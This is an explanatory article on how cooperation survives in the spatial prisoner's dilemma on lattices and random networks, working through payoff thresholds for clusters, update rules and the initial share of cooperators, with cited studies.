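# How cooperation survives in the spatial prisoner's dilemma on networks: clusters, their edges and the critical temptation

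## What is the spatial prisoner's dilemma, and why does cooperation die without a network?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two cooperators each score more than two defectors. In the spatial prisoner's dilemma, many players sit on a network, and each plays only with its neighbours and may occasionally copy one of them. Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated the game on a grid in 1992 and found that cooperators could persist indefinitely. Biologists and physicists have since studied when and why this happens.

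*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes two ways to interpret the copying. In the biological interpretation, payoff stands for reproductive success, and a player that "copies" its neighbour has died and the neighbour's offspring has taken its place. In the cultural interpretation, people see who is doing well and imitate them. The mathematics is the same for both, and neither requires players to reason about the game.

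### Four payoffs, and then one

Two cooperators each get the reward R, and two defectors each get the punishment P. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S.

Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, derive these numbers from an act of help in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. This version is often called the donation game. Mutual cooperation gives each player b − c, and mutual defection gives each 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets b and the cooperator gets −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Facing a defector, it gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting earns c more in both cases because it avoids the cost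 of helping, so two players who reason this way end up with 0 each when they could have had 2. Neither can do better by switching alone, which makes mutual defection a Nash equilibrium.

Szabó and Tőke's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* adds a second condition, 2R > T + S, which ensures that a pair earns more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

Most work on networks keeps only one of the four payoffs free:

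| Own choice | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | T | 0 |

Setting R = 1 and P = 0 loses no generality if all players have equally many neighbours. The copying rule that Szabó and Tőke use depends only on payoff differences, so adding a constant to all four payoffs has no effect. Multiplying all four by the same factor only changes the scale against which noise is measured. Setting S = 0 as well is a real assumption, because it puts the game on the border of the prisoner's dilemma, where a player facing a defector gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects.

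This border case is usually called the weak prisoner's dilemma (*Collective behavior and evolutionary games*, 2013). If S is above P, the game becomes the snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector and the two types can coexist without a network. The simplified game may therefore be too favourable to cooperators. According to Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Nowak and May found the same qualitative behaviour when they made S slightly negative. *Different reactions to adverse neighborhoods in games of cooperation* (2012) notes more cautiously that the weak form can in general have different properties from the strict one. The thresholds do move, as numbers further on will show.

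Each player either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them, and has no memory of earlier rounds. Its payoff is the sum over its neighbours, so a cooperator earns 1 for every cooperating neighbour and a defector earns T. The players are kept this simple to rule out retaliation as the explanation for cooperation. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperation prevailed through strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move. Szabó and Tőke's cooperators can't retaliate in this way but still survive on a lattice, so their protection has to come from who meets whom.

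### The networks

A network, or graph, consists of nodes joined by links. Here each node holds one player, and linked players are neighbours. A player's degree, k, is the number of neighbours it has.

On a square lattice, the players sit at the crossings of a grid. Each has four neighbours (k = 4) if only the nearest crossings count, and eight (k = 8) if the diagonal ones count too. Simulations usually join the left edge of the grid to the right and the top to the bottom, so that every player has the same number of neighbours.

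A random regular graph also gives every player the same degree, but it draws each player's partners at random from the whole population. A square lattice has many loops of four players. On a large random regular graph, such short loops are so rare that the network around almost any player looks like a branching tree, which is why *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) contrasts these graphs with the lattice. The links stay fixed once drawn, so each player meets the same partners every round, unlike in a population where everybody mixes.

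In some models, including Szabó and Tőke's, which follows Nowak and May, players also play against themselves. This adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff and nothing to a defector's. On the four-neighbour lattice, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours therefore earns 5 instead of 4, while a lone defector among cooperators still earns 4T.

### Two ways of copying

Under **best-neighbour imitation**, which many papers call unconditional imitation, all players update at the same time. Each player compares its payoff with those of all its neighbours and copies the strategy of the highest earner. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* uses a version in which a player switches only if its best neighbour earned strictly more than it did. The rule is deterministic, so the starting arrangement determines everything that follows.

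Under **pairwise comparison**, a simulation draws one player at random, and that player looks at one randomly chosen neighbour. It copies this neighbour with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]).

The parameter K is the noise. Suppose T = 1.1 on the four-neighbour lattice, where players do not play against themselves. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3. Its fourth neighbour is a defector that also has three cooperating neighbours, so it earns 3.3. At K = 0.1, if the cooperator compares itself with this defector, it copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 95 per cent. If the defector compares itself with the cooperator instead, it switches to cooperation with a probability of just under 5 per cent. At K = 1, these probabilities are 57 and 43 per cent.

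So the difference of 0.3 is nearly decisive at one noise level and barely noticeable at the other. As K approaches zero, players copy better earners and never worse ones. For very large K, the player in effect tosses a coin, as Hauert and Szabó put it. They attribute the noise to varying payoffs or to mistakes in the decision. Biologists tend to use the inverse, 1/K, and call it the strength of selection, so their "weak selection" means very large noise.

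The two rules can lead the same player to different strategies. If one of the three cooperating neighbours in the example has only cooperators around it, it earns 4, more than the defector's 3.3, so under best-neighbour imitation the cooperator would keep cooperating. Under pairwise comparison, the cooperator could still copy the defector if it happened to pick that neighbour for comparison.

The timing of updates also affects the outcome. When all players update together, the pattern on a lattice can freeze or cycle forever through a few arrangements, and the number of cooperators may depend on the starting arrangement. Szabó and Fáth report that frozen patterns do not occur when players update one at a time by noisy pairwise comparison. The population ends up all cooperating, all defecting, or settled into a mixture whose composition does not depend on the starting arrangement.

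Under either rule, players can only copy a strategy that a neighbor already uses, so cooperation cannot return once the last cooperator is gone. Physicists call such a state absorbing, and the game has two: all cooperators and all defectors.

### The well-mixed population

Without a network, each player in a very large population meets k partners drawn afresh at random, and a fraction ρ of the players cooperate. Physicists call this the mean-field case. Szabó and Fáth work it out for general payoffs, and with the simplified payoffs it takes only a few lines.

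On average, kρ of a player's partners are cooperators, whatever the player itself does. The payoffs are therefore

U_C = kρ for a cooperator, and U_D = kTρ for a defector.

The defector's lead is U_D − U_C = k(T − 1)ρ. It is positive as long as T exceeds 1 and any cooperators remain.

Next comes the copying. A defector with a chance to update looks at a cooperator with probability ρ and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp[(U_D − U_C)/K]). A cooperator looks at a defector with probability 1 − ρ and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp[−(U_D − U_C)/K]). Defectors make up a fraction 1 − ρ of the population, so cooperation gains at the rate

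(1 − ρ) · ρ / (1 + exp[(U_D − U_C)/K])

and loses at the rate

ρ · (1 − ρ) / (1 + exp[−(U_D − U_C)/K]).

Both rates contain the factor ρ(1 − ρ), because a change needs one player of each type. The difference between the two copying probabilities is a hyperbolic tangent, a function that has the same sign as its argument and levels off at 1. Subtracting losses from gains gives

dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh[(U_D − U_C)/2K].

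When T is above 1, the right-hand side is negative for every ρ between 0 and 1, whatever the values of k and K. Cooperators therefore decline from any mixed starting point until none remain.

Noise does change the pace of the decline. If each player gets one chance to update per unit of time on average, then with k = 4, T = 1.1 and half the population cooperating, the share of cooperators falls at a rate of 0.19 per unit of time at K = 0.1 and about 0.025 at K = 1. The decline also slows over time, because defectors have fewer cooperators to exploit and their payoff advantage shrinks with ρ. When ρ is small, the equation reduces to dρ/dt ≈ −[k(T − 1)/2K]ρ², and the share of cooperators falls in proportion to 1/t. In the K = 0.1 example, about 0.5% of players still cooperate after 100 units of time. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator among defectors earns P − S less in every game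 than it would by defecting, so the defectors' advantage does not shrink to zero and the last cooperators disappear exponentially fast.

The result does not depend on the exact form of the copying rule. In the replicator equation, the standard model of evolutionary game theory, a type grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. For two types this gives dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ)(U_C − U_D), which is again negative for every ρ between 0 and 1.

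The extinction of cooperation does depend on players copying one another. Szabó and Fáth also consider players who, instead of copying, choose the better reply to the current mix of strategies, with some error. In that model, some cooperators always remain when there is noise. With the simplified payoffs and the same k = 4 and T = 1.1, their formula gives a cooperator share of about 26 per cent at K = 0.1 and 45 per cent at K = 1. But these cooperators remain because players keep making mistakes, and their share drops to zero without noise.

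A network can break the first step of the derivation. In a mixed population, cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often, so the factor ρ appears in both payoffs and only 1 and T remain to be compared. Suppose a fraction p of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, and a fraction q of a defector's. Then U_C = kp and U_D = kTq, and cooperators earn more on average whenever p/q exceeds T. At T = 1.1, if half of a defector's neighbours cooperate, more than 55 per cent of a cooperator's must do so. Copying from neighbours tends to raise p relative to q, since a player that has just copied a cooperator has at least one cooperating neighbour. But a higher average payoff does not guarantee that cooperation survives, because players change strategy only where the two types touch, and cooperators there have fewer cooperating neighbours than the average cooperator.

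### Two meanings of survival

A finite population of copiers cannot keep both types forever. With noise in the copying, chance eventually leads to one of the two absorbing states, all cooperators or all defectors. When Szabó and Fáth or Hauert and Szabó describe cooperators as surviving, they mean that in a large population the two types coexist for any practical length of time, with the share of cooperators fluctuating around a steady value. This usage is justified because, as Traulsen and Hauert note, the average time until one type takes over grows exponentially with population size when the equations for an infinite population predict stable coexistence. Hauert and Szabó simulated the plain game with between 160,000 and a million players. They let the population settle, then averaged over 10,000 to a million further steps, in each of which every player had on average one chance to update.

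The other meaning suits small populations and very noisy copying, where one strategy takes over fairly soon and the question is which one. If payoffs had no influence on copying in a population of one cooperator and N − 1 defectors, every player would have the same chance of being the one whose strategy eventually fills the population, so cooperation would take over with probability 1/N. This still holds on a network where some positions are better than others, provided the cooperator starts at a random position. Selection favours cooperation in this sense if payoffs raise the probability above 1/N. The often-quoted condition that the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c must exceed the number of neighbours comes from the theory of this very noisy limit.

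*The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) shows both regimes on one lattice of 100 by 100 players with T = 1.7. It uses a different copying rule, in which all neighbours of a vacant place compete to fill it. At a selection strength of 0.1, cooperators and defectors form a fluctuating mixture. At 0.01, the population drifts almost as if payoffs did not matter and quickly becomes uniform.

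Without a network, cooperation fails by the second standard too. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) derive the probability that a strategy takes over a well-mixed population of any size under pairwise comparison. In one of their examples, 20 players all play each other, with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. A defector then earns 21 more than a cooperator, whatever the mix of strategies. At K = 100, this lead has only a modest effect on each act of copying, but their formula gives a lone cooperator about a 0.36 per cent chance of taking over, against 5 per cent if payoffs had no effect. Starting with ten cooperators raises the chance to 11 per cent, against 50 per cent if payoffs had no effect. At K = 10, the lone cooperator's chance is around 4 in a billion billion.

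### The critical temptation

For survival in the first sense, the critical temptation, T_c, is the value of T above which cooperators die out under a given network, copying rule and noise level. In a well-mixed population T_c = 1, and the change is abrupt, with everyone ending up cooperating when T is just below 1 and nobody doing so when it is just above. The amount by which T_c exceeds 1 on a network measures how much that network helps cooperators survive.

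A square lattice with four neighbours can help cooperators only slightly. Szabó and Fáth give T_c = 1.073 for pairwise comparison at K = 0.4, so cooperators die out even when exploiting a cooperator pays only 8 per cent more than mutual cooperation. Szabó and Tőke found 1.664 on the same lattice at a similar noise level, K = 0.5. Almost all of the difference arises because only they had each player also play against itself. The choice of S has a smaller but visible effect. Hauert and Szabó use a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator loses T − 1 to every defector it meets, and at K = 0.1 their cooperators vanish at T = 1.021. In the donation game this corresponds to a benefit about 48 times the cost. With S = 0 and the same lattice and noise, Szabó and Fáth's data show cooperators surviving at T = 1.03. Critical temptations from different papers can therefore be compared only after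 checking the payoffs and who plays whom.

There is usually also a lower threshold of T, below which defectors die out. In Szabó and Fáth's example it is T = 0.952, which is outside the prisoner's dilemma because the dilemma requires T above 1. The threshold can rise above 1 if each player also plays against itself. For example, in Szabó and Tőke's model at K = 0.5, cooperators take over the lattice for any T up to about 1.27, even though defecting still earns a higher payoff against every cooperating neighbour.

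Under best-neighbour imitation, the outcome can depend on the starting arrangement, so a reported T_c applies to a particular kind of start, most often a random one with equal numbers of both types. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* calls a temptation a "critical value" even though some cooperation remains beyond it. Without noise, a few cooperators can survive in favourable parts of a network long after the rest have gone.

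## How does a cluster hold when its edge members earn less than the defectors beside them?

Under best-neighbour imitation, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster can earn less than the defector next to it and still keep cooperating, because it copies its highest-earning neighbour and stays a cooperator if that neighbour is one. The clearest case is a 3 × 3 block on the eight-neighbour lattice, the smallest cluster in which a member, the one at the centre, has no defecting neighbour.

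### Nine cooperators among defectors

With the simplified payoffs, the block (in bold) and the ring of defectors around it earn:

| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2T | **3** | **5** | **3** | 2T |
| 3T | **5** | **8** | **5** | 3T |
| 2T | **3** | **5** | **3** | 2T |
| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |

The highest-earning defectors are opposite the middle of a side, where each touches three cooperators and earns 3T. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* derives three regimes from these payoffs.

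The block grows when T is below 5/3. A defector earning 3T switches because the side member in front of it earns 5, which is more than 3T. The defectors earning 2T also touch a side member, and their highest-earning defecting neighbor earns 3T, so they switch under the same condition. The four defectors at the outer corners touch only one cooperator, a corner member earning 3, and have defecting neighbors earning 2T, so they switch only if T is below 3/2. According to Nowak's *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2006), the block grows into ever larger squares when T is below 3/2, while between 3/2 and 5/3 it first becomes a rounded cross of 21 cooperators and then continues to spread.

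When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, an isolated 3×3 block of cooperators neither grows nor shrinks. At T = 1.8, for example, the best defectors earn 5.4, so they don't copy the side members, which earn 5. A corner cooperator earns only 3 and has two defector neighbours earning 5.4, but it also touches the centre, which earns 8. The other edge members touch the centre too, so all eight stay cooperators as long as 3T is less than 8.

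When T is above 8/3, every edge member has a defector neighbour that earns more than the centre, so all eight switch at once. The centre had the highest payoff among its own neighbours, so it cooperates for one more step, then earns nothing and defects too. Values of T this high fall outside the usual prisoner's dilemma, because the condition 2R > T + S keeps T below 2 when S = 0. Within the dilemma, an isolated 3 × 3 block therefore never decays under this rule.

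Smaller clusters lack this protection. In a 2 × 2 block, every member earns 3 and the defectors along its sides earn 2T. The block grows if T is below 3/2 and disappears in one step if T is above it. A 2 × 3 rectangle also has a single threshold, at 5/3, because its two best members earn 5 and the best defectors earn 3T. McAvity, Bristow and colleagues (2011) point out in *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* that making the block larger than 3 × 3 adds no further protection. Along any longer straight side, the edge members still earn 5, the defectors facing them earn 3T, and the cooperators one row further in earn 8.

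### Blocks of defectors, and players who play themselves

Defectors get no such support from one another. A lone defector among cooperators earns 8T, more than anyone else, so all eight of its neighbours copy it. In the next round it sits in the middle of a 3 × 3 block of defectors and earns 0. The defectors at the block's corners now earn the most in the block, 5T each, because each touches five cooperators.

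The next step depends on how 5T compares with the payoffs of the cooperators nearby, as Nowak works out. Below T = 6/5, all eight new defectors switch back, and the block shrinks to the single defector it started from. Between 6/5 and 7/5, it shrinks to a cross of five and then to one. Between 7/5 and 8/5, the block stays as it is, because the cooperators around it, which would otherwise copy the corner defectors, also touch cooperators further out that earn 8. Above 8/5, 5T exceeds 8 and the block grows.

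So compact blocks of cooperators can grow when T is below 5/3, and blocks of defectors can grow when T is above 8/5. Between these values both can grow. A large square of defectors then gains ground at its corners, where 5T is more than 8, and loses ground along its sides, where 3T is less than 5. Its outline breaks up, with cooperators advancing where the border is straight and defectors advancing where it is ragged.

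In Nowak and May's 1992 model, where players also play against themselves, a cooperator at the centre of a block earns 9, one on a side earns 6 and one at a corner earns 4, while the defectors' payoffs stay the same. Blocks of cooperators grow when 6 > 3T, which means T < 2, and blocks of defectors grow when 5T > 9, which means T > 1.8. Both therefore grow when T is between 1.8 and 2.

In that range Nowak and May found patterns that kept changing throughout their simulations. Clusters of cooperators grew, collided and broke apart, and new ones formed from the pieces, but the share of cooperators stayed close to 32 per cent. Nowak gives about 30 per cent for the version without self-play, at T = 1.65 on a lattice of 100 by 100. Most starting arrangements lead to the same share. At T = 1.55 a motionless network of defectors runs through a mostly cooperative population, and at T = 1.7 a few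 motionless clusters of cooperators remain among defectors. In both cases the final share depends heavily on the starting arrangement.

The shifting patterns can be perfectly regular if the starting arrangement is. When Nowak places a single defector in the middle of a lattice of cooperators, the rules preserve the symmetry, and the lattice runs through a long series of carpet-like designs. The number of possible arrangements is finite, so the series must eventually repeat or stop, though this can take a very long time.

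### When being exploited costs something

All of these thresholds assume S = 0, so a cooperator loses nothing when it meets a defector. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, gives the growth condition for any S. A side member of the block touches five cooperators and three defectors, so it earns 5 + 3S. The defector opposite still earns 3T, and the block grows along its sides if

T < 5/3 + S.

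On the four-neighbour lattice, a 2 × 2 block of cooperators is large enough to hold. Each member touches two cooperators and two defectors and earns 2 + 2S, while each defector beside the block touches one cooperator and earns T. The block grows if T < 2 + 2S.

Hauert proposes these conditions as a rule of thumb for the whole population. In his simulations of the prisoner's dilemma on grids of 51 by 51 players, they roughly marked the limit of lasting cooperation when 20 per cent of the players cooperated at the start. When 80 per cent did, the limit was harder to see under best-neighbour imitation because many frozen clusters survived beyond it.

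The condition for a block to hold does not include S, because the centre meets no defectors and earns 8 however much the members around it lose to exploitation. A negative S therefore makes a block stop growing much sooner, but does not make it easier to destroy.

In the donation game, a block can hold at a much higher cost than it can grow at. Rescaling the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 gives T = b/(b − c) and S = 1 − T. Growth along the sides then requires T < 4/3, so the cost must be less than a quarter of the benefit. McAvity and colleagues get the same figure directly from the payoffs, since a side member receives 5b and pays 8c while the defector opposite receives 3b. The block holds as long as 8(b − c) exceeds 3b, or c/b < 5/8, which again corresponds to T = 8/3.

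| Eight neighbours, isolated blocks | S = 0 | S = 0, with self-play | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 block of cooperators grows | T < 3/2 | T < 2 | T < 8/7 |
| 3 × 3 block of cooperators grows | T < 5/3 | T < 2 | T < 4/3 |
| 3 × 3 block of cooperators holds | T < 8/3 | T < 3 | T < 8/3 |
| 3 × 3 block of defectors grows | T > 8/5 | T > 9/5 | T > 8/5 |

In the donation game, there is no longer a range in which both kinds of block grow, because blocks of cooperators stop growing at 4/3 and blocks of defectors start only at 8/5. Even a small negative S can close the range. By Hauert's formula, 5/3 + S is above 8/5 only if S is greater than −1/15. Nowak and May's patterns did survive when they made S slightly negative, but this arithmetic suggests that the patterns might not survive a much lower S.

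McAvity and colleagues simulated the donation game on a lattice of 200 by 200 players. In the version of their model that reduces to plain cooperators and defectors, about 90 per cent of players cooperated when c/b was below 1/4. Above that value, defectors took over most of the lattice and left only small clusters of cooperators.

### Four neighbours, and a cluster that stops at thirteen

Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, do the same kind of analysis for borders of any shape on the four-neighbour lattice. They classify each player at a border by how many of its neighbours cooperate, and ask whether a cooperator with s cooperating neighbours earns more than a defector with s − 1. With the simplified payoffs, the comparisons are 2 against T, 3 against 2T and 4 against 3T.

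If the cooperator wins all three comparisons, which requires T < 4/3, cooperators end up in the majority in large, stable domains. The last comparison matters most at the edge. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3T, more than any edge member it touches. But each of these edge members has a neighbour further inside that earns 4, and Schweitzer and colleagues describe this inner cooperator as backing them. When T is between 4/3 and 3/2, the inner cooperator earns less than a defector with three cooperating neighbours. Such defectors break into the clusters, which grow, split and grow again without settling. Nowak reports shifting patterns in the same range.

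In a third regime, cooperators survive only as small clusters. Schweitzer and colleagues illustrate it with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4.5 and P = 1, starting from a single 3 × 3 block. Each player's payoff is its average over four games:

- In the block, the centre earns 3, the side members 2.25 and the corners 1.5. Every defector next to the block touches one cooperator and earns 1.875.
- The four defectors opposite the middle of a side see a member earning 2.25 and switch. The eight defectors beside the corners see only 1.5 and do not. The cluster now has 13 members and the shape of a diamond.
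- The four new members at the tips touch just one cooperator each and earn 0.75. The defectors in the notches between them touch two cooperators and earn 2.75.
- Each tip also touches a former side member, which now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The same is true of the former corners. No cooperator switches, and no defector sees a cooperator that earns more than it does, so the cluster stops changing.

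The tips hold even though each defector next to them earns more than twice as much. They hold because 3 is greater than 2.75.

The cluster stops growing because cooperators lose payoff when defectors exploit them. Rescaled to R = 1 and P = 0, the payoffs are T = 1.75 and S = −0.5, and Hauert's condition for growth at the corners would require T < 1. If S were 0 and T still 1.75, a corner cooperator would earn 2 and the defector beside it 1.75, and the block would send out arms three players wide in all four directions. Nowak describes clusters growing horizontally and vertically for T between 3/2 and 2, but Schweitzer and colleagues assign the same range to their regime of small clusters. For an isolated block with S = 0, the payoffs support Nowak's description.

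In the two remaining regimes, defectors almost always win. In one, cooperators can hold a straight border between two halves of the lattice, but any irregularity in it lets defectors invade. In the other, a defector with a single cooperating neighbour earns more than a cooperator with four, so nothing can stop defectors from spreading. Neither regime occurs with the simplified payoffs for T below 2. The usual textbook payoffs, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, lie exactly on the boundary between small clusters and the straight-border regime, and cooperators die out from a random start.

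### Cooperators nearby can destroy a cluster

So far each block has had only defectors around it. In a random starting arrangement, other cooperators nearby raise the payoffs of the defectors bordering the block. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* notes that 3 × 3 blocks on the eight-neighbour lattice stay frozen only if stray cooperators do not raise these defectors' payoffs.

At T = 1.7, the defector opposite the middle of one side of a frozen block earns 5.1. If it also touches one stray cooperator, it earns 6.8, still less than the centre's 8. With two strays it earns 8.5, so the three block members it touches copy it. The remaining six form a 2 × 3 rectangle whose best members earn 5, and all six touch a defector earning 5.1. One step later, the whole block and both strays are gone.

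Two clusters can harm each other in the same way. In the small-cluster regime of Schweitzer and colleagues, a defector between two nearby clusters may have four cooperating neighbours. This gives it the highest possible payoff, and defection spreads from there. Several clusters can therefore survive only if they are far enough apart. How many cooperators remain at high temptation depends on how often a random start produces a suitable block with enough space around it.

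Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, use this to challenge the usual explanation, arguing that survival involves much more than forming clusters. If compact clusters were all that mattered, cooperation should increase steadily with a network's clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. They tested this prediction by rewiring lattices and rings step by step without changing any player's degree. Players imitated their best-scoring neighbour, and payoffs satisfied S = 1 − T, as in the donation game.

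When half the players cooperated at the start, the ordered networks ended up with more cooperators than fully random ones, but cooperation did not fall steadily as more links were rewired. On rings, where each player's neighbours are the nearest players on either side, rewiring very few links caused a steep drop in cooperation, because a cluster there can expand in only two directions and a few changed links can block both.

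When only 10 per cent cooperated at the start, the ordered networks lost all their cooperators more often than the random ones did. In runs where some cooperators survived, their final shares looked much as before. So the same network could make cooperation less likely to survive the first few steps but help it spread afterwards.

The smallest clusters help to explain this. On the eight-neighbour lattice, any group of three cooperators dies out, because some defector always touches enough of them to earn more than they do. On a random network, usually no defector touches more than one member of a chain of three. If T is also below k/(k − 1), where k is the degree, the middle member earns more than any of the surrounding defectors, and the chain holds.

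Stray cooperators are also more dangerous to a cluster on the lattice than on a random network. Each defector along the side of a 2 × 2 block already touches two members, so a single stray raises its payoff to 3T, while the members earn 3 or less. If this happens on two opposite sides, the block disappears. On a random network, a defector next to a cluster usually touches only one member, so it needs more strays to out-earn the members. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman treated each cluster as isolated when they estimated how often cooperators would take over, and their estimate was too high.

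The payoff comparisons still hold despite this objection, since they also explain why the blocks in these examples fall. But the objection shows that compactness has a drawback, because the short loops that connect a corner cooperator to the centre also connect a single defector to three members of the block.

### Comparing with one neighbour only

The protection from inside the cluster depends on players comparing themselves with all their neighbours. Under pairwise comparison, a corner cooperator that draws the centre stays a cooperator because both already cooperate. If it draws a defector, only their two payoffs count, so the centre's payoff of 8 has no effect. The centre then helps edge members only by adding 1 to each one's payoff.

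In the 3 × 3 block at T = 1.7 and K = 0.1, without self-play, a corner member earns 3. Four of its eight neighbours are defectors that earn more, two of them 5.1 and two 3.4, and the corner almost certainly copies any of these it draws. Its chance of defecting at its first update is therefore about 50 per cent, compared with zero under best-neighbour imitation. A side member earns 5, and only one defecting neighbour earns more, at 5.1, so its chance of defecting is about 9 per cent.

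Some of the surrounding defectors also switch to cooperation, mostly those that earn 2T and draw a side member. If every player in the block and the ring around it updated once, based on the payoffs in the table, the block would lose 2.4 members and gain 1.7 on average, and its sides would no longer be straight. Nowak observes that randomness in copying breaks up straight borders, and that irregular borders favour defectors.

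Hauert's simulations help separate the effect of looking at one neighbour from two other differences between the rules, timing and the copying of worse earners. Frozen blocks survived whether players updated all together or one at a time, as long as each copied its best neighbour. A rule under which players copied only neighbours that earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings, still destroyed the blocks.

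The range from 5/3 to 8/3, in which a block neither grows nor shrinks, therefore results from best-neighbour imitation. The growth condition carries over better to other update rules because it compares an edge member with the defector beside it, but according to EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial, noise tends to shrink the range of temptations in which clusters survive. Under pairwise comparison, clusters keep losing members at their edges even when T is low, and cooperation lasts only if the remaining cooperators convert defectors at least as fast as others defect.

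## How do a few surviving cooperators found new clusters?

When a simulation starts from a random arrangement, the share of cooperators usually falls steeply and then climbs again. Masuda and Aihara (2003), in *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks*, describe how defectors first take over the cooperators outside clusters, leaving only tight clusters, which then begin to grow. The early losses are heavy because, in a random arrangement, cooperators have on average no more cooperating neighbours than defectors do, just as in a well-mixed population. A few cooperators do have more because they happen to start in compact groups.

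Wang, Kokubo and colleagues (2013), in *Insight into the so-called spatial reciprocity*, named the two stages the enduring period and the expanding period. They found that the final level of cooperation depends on whether a "perfect C cluster" has formed by the end of the enduring period, and on how that cluster then expands. *Influence of bolstering network reciprocity in the evolutionary spatial Prisoner's Dilemma game* divides the process in the same way and describes this cluster as the smallest patch that can expand. Wang, Kokubo and colleagues also found that under a deterministic copying rule, clusters grew with smooth edges and cooperators could come to dominate. Under rules that involve chance, the edges were rough and cooperators did less well.

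A root cooperator, a term used here because no settled one exists, is the cooperator or small group of cooperators from which a new cluster grows by repeated copying. Gomez Portillo (2012), in *Cooperation and its evolution in growing systems with cultural reproduction*, uses "cooperative seed" for something similar in networks that gain players over time. Cooperation in those networks is unstable until they contain a small core of cooperators, and the core has to be larger when payoffs influence copying less. Zhihai Rong and colleagues traced who copies whom in the spatial game. They found that the longer a player keeps cooperating, the more likely its neighbours are to copy it, according to Lab Manager's *Prisoner's Dilemma Game Reveals Cooperation Leads to Leadership* (2019).

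At low noise, a lone cooperator cannot found a new cluster, because it earns nothing while every defector beside it earns T. Two linked cooperators earn 1 each, still less than T. A chain of three can survive under best-neighbour imitation, but its ends earn only 1, so under pairwise comparison they may copy a defector.

A group of cooperators that survives may still not grow. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman show that on a random network under best-neighbour imitation, a chain of three cooperators can expand into a star-shaped group of k + 1 players, but this group keeps growing only if two of its outer members are neighbours. A chain of three can therefore be the root of a growing cluster in some parts of a random network but not in others. On a lattice, an isolated 2 × 2 block can grow wherever it lies if T is low enough.

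### How many cooperators should there be at the start?

Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, found that starting with more cooperators does not always leave more at the end. They simulated 10,000 players on the four-neighbour lattice under best-neighbour imitation, with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.2. Cooperation ended up highest when only about 15 per cent of the players cooperated at the start. Most runs that started with fewer cooperators lost them all. Cooperators survived in every run that started with more, but so did many defectors.

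The number of 2 × 2 blocks of cooperators may explain why the best starting share is so low. At these payoffs, an isolated 2 × 2 block can grow. If a fraction p of N players cooperate at random, the lattice contains Np⁴ such blocks on average. For 10,000 players, that makes about five blocks at 15 per cent, 625 at 50 per cent and only 0.06 at 5 per cent. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman estimate the chance that at least one block exists as 1 − (1 − p⁴)^N, which gives 99 per cent when p is 0.15 and 6 per cent when it is 0.05. So 15 per cent is roughly the lowest share at which a lattice of this size reliably contains a block that can grow. A lattice of a million players would have about six blocks at a share of 5 per cent, so the best starting share probably falls as the lattice gets larger.

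Shigaki and colleagues compared runs that started with 15 and 85 per cent cooperators. In the runs that started with 15 per cent, clusters became fewer, larger and more compact throughout both periods. In those that started with 85 per cent, clusters first broke into smaller, less compact pieces, and this trend reversed only in the expanding period. By then so many clusters had survived that they blocked one another's expansion, and defectors remained in the gaps.

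A gap can persist because a defector that touches three cooperators earns more than any of them, so none of them can convert it. A cluster with open space around it meets fewer such defectors.

Starting with few cooperators does not help on every network or by every measure of success. Shigaki and colleagues found that on networks where some players have far more neighbours than others, a high initial share of cooperators usually helped, because it made the best-connected players more likely to start as cooperators. *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2015) finds that cooperators join into a single cluster spanning the population only when their initial share exceeds a threshold.

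### A tree of triangles

Best-neighbour imitation lets a whole edge of a cluster advance at once, but under pairwise comparison the cluster has to grow one neighbour at a time, and each new cooperator raises the payoffs of the defectors around it. *Cooperation in noisy case* (Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, 2006) explains why some networks allow this growth at low noise. Its example is a network in which every player has four neighbours and belongs to two triangles, and any two triangles share at most one player.

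Suppose that three players, F, G and H, form a triangle of cooperators among defectors. F's other triangle contains two defectors, X and Y.

1. F, G and H earn 2 each. X and Y touch only one cooperator, F, and earn T each. If X draws F for comparison, it copies F, since T is less than 2.
2. X now earns only 1, because F is its sole cooperating neighbour. F's payoff rises to 3. Y touches both F and X, so its payoff rises to 2T.
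3. If Y draws F, it compares 2T with 3 and switches if T is below 3/2.
4. F now earns 4, while X and Y earn 2 each and face defectors that earn T. They are in the same position as the original three and can recruit in their turn.

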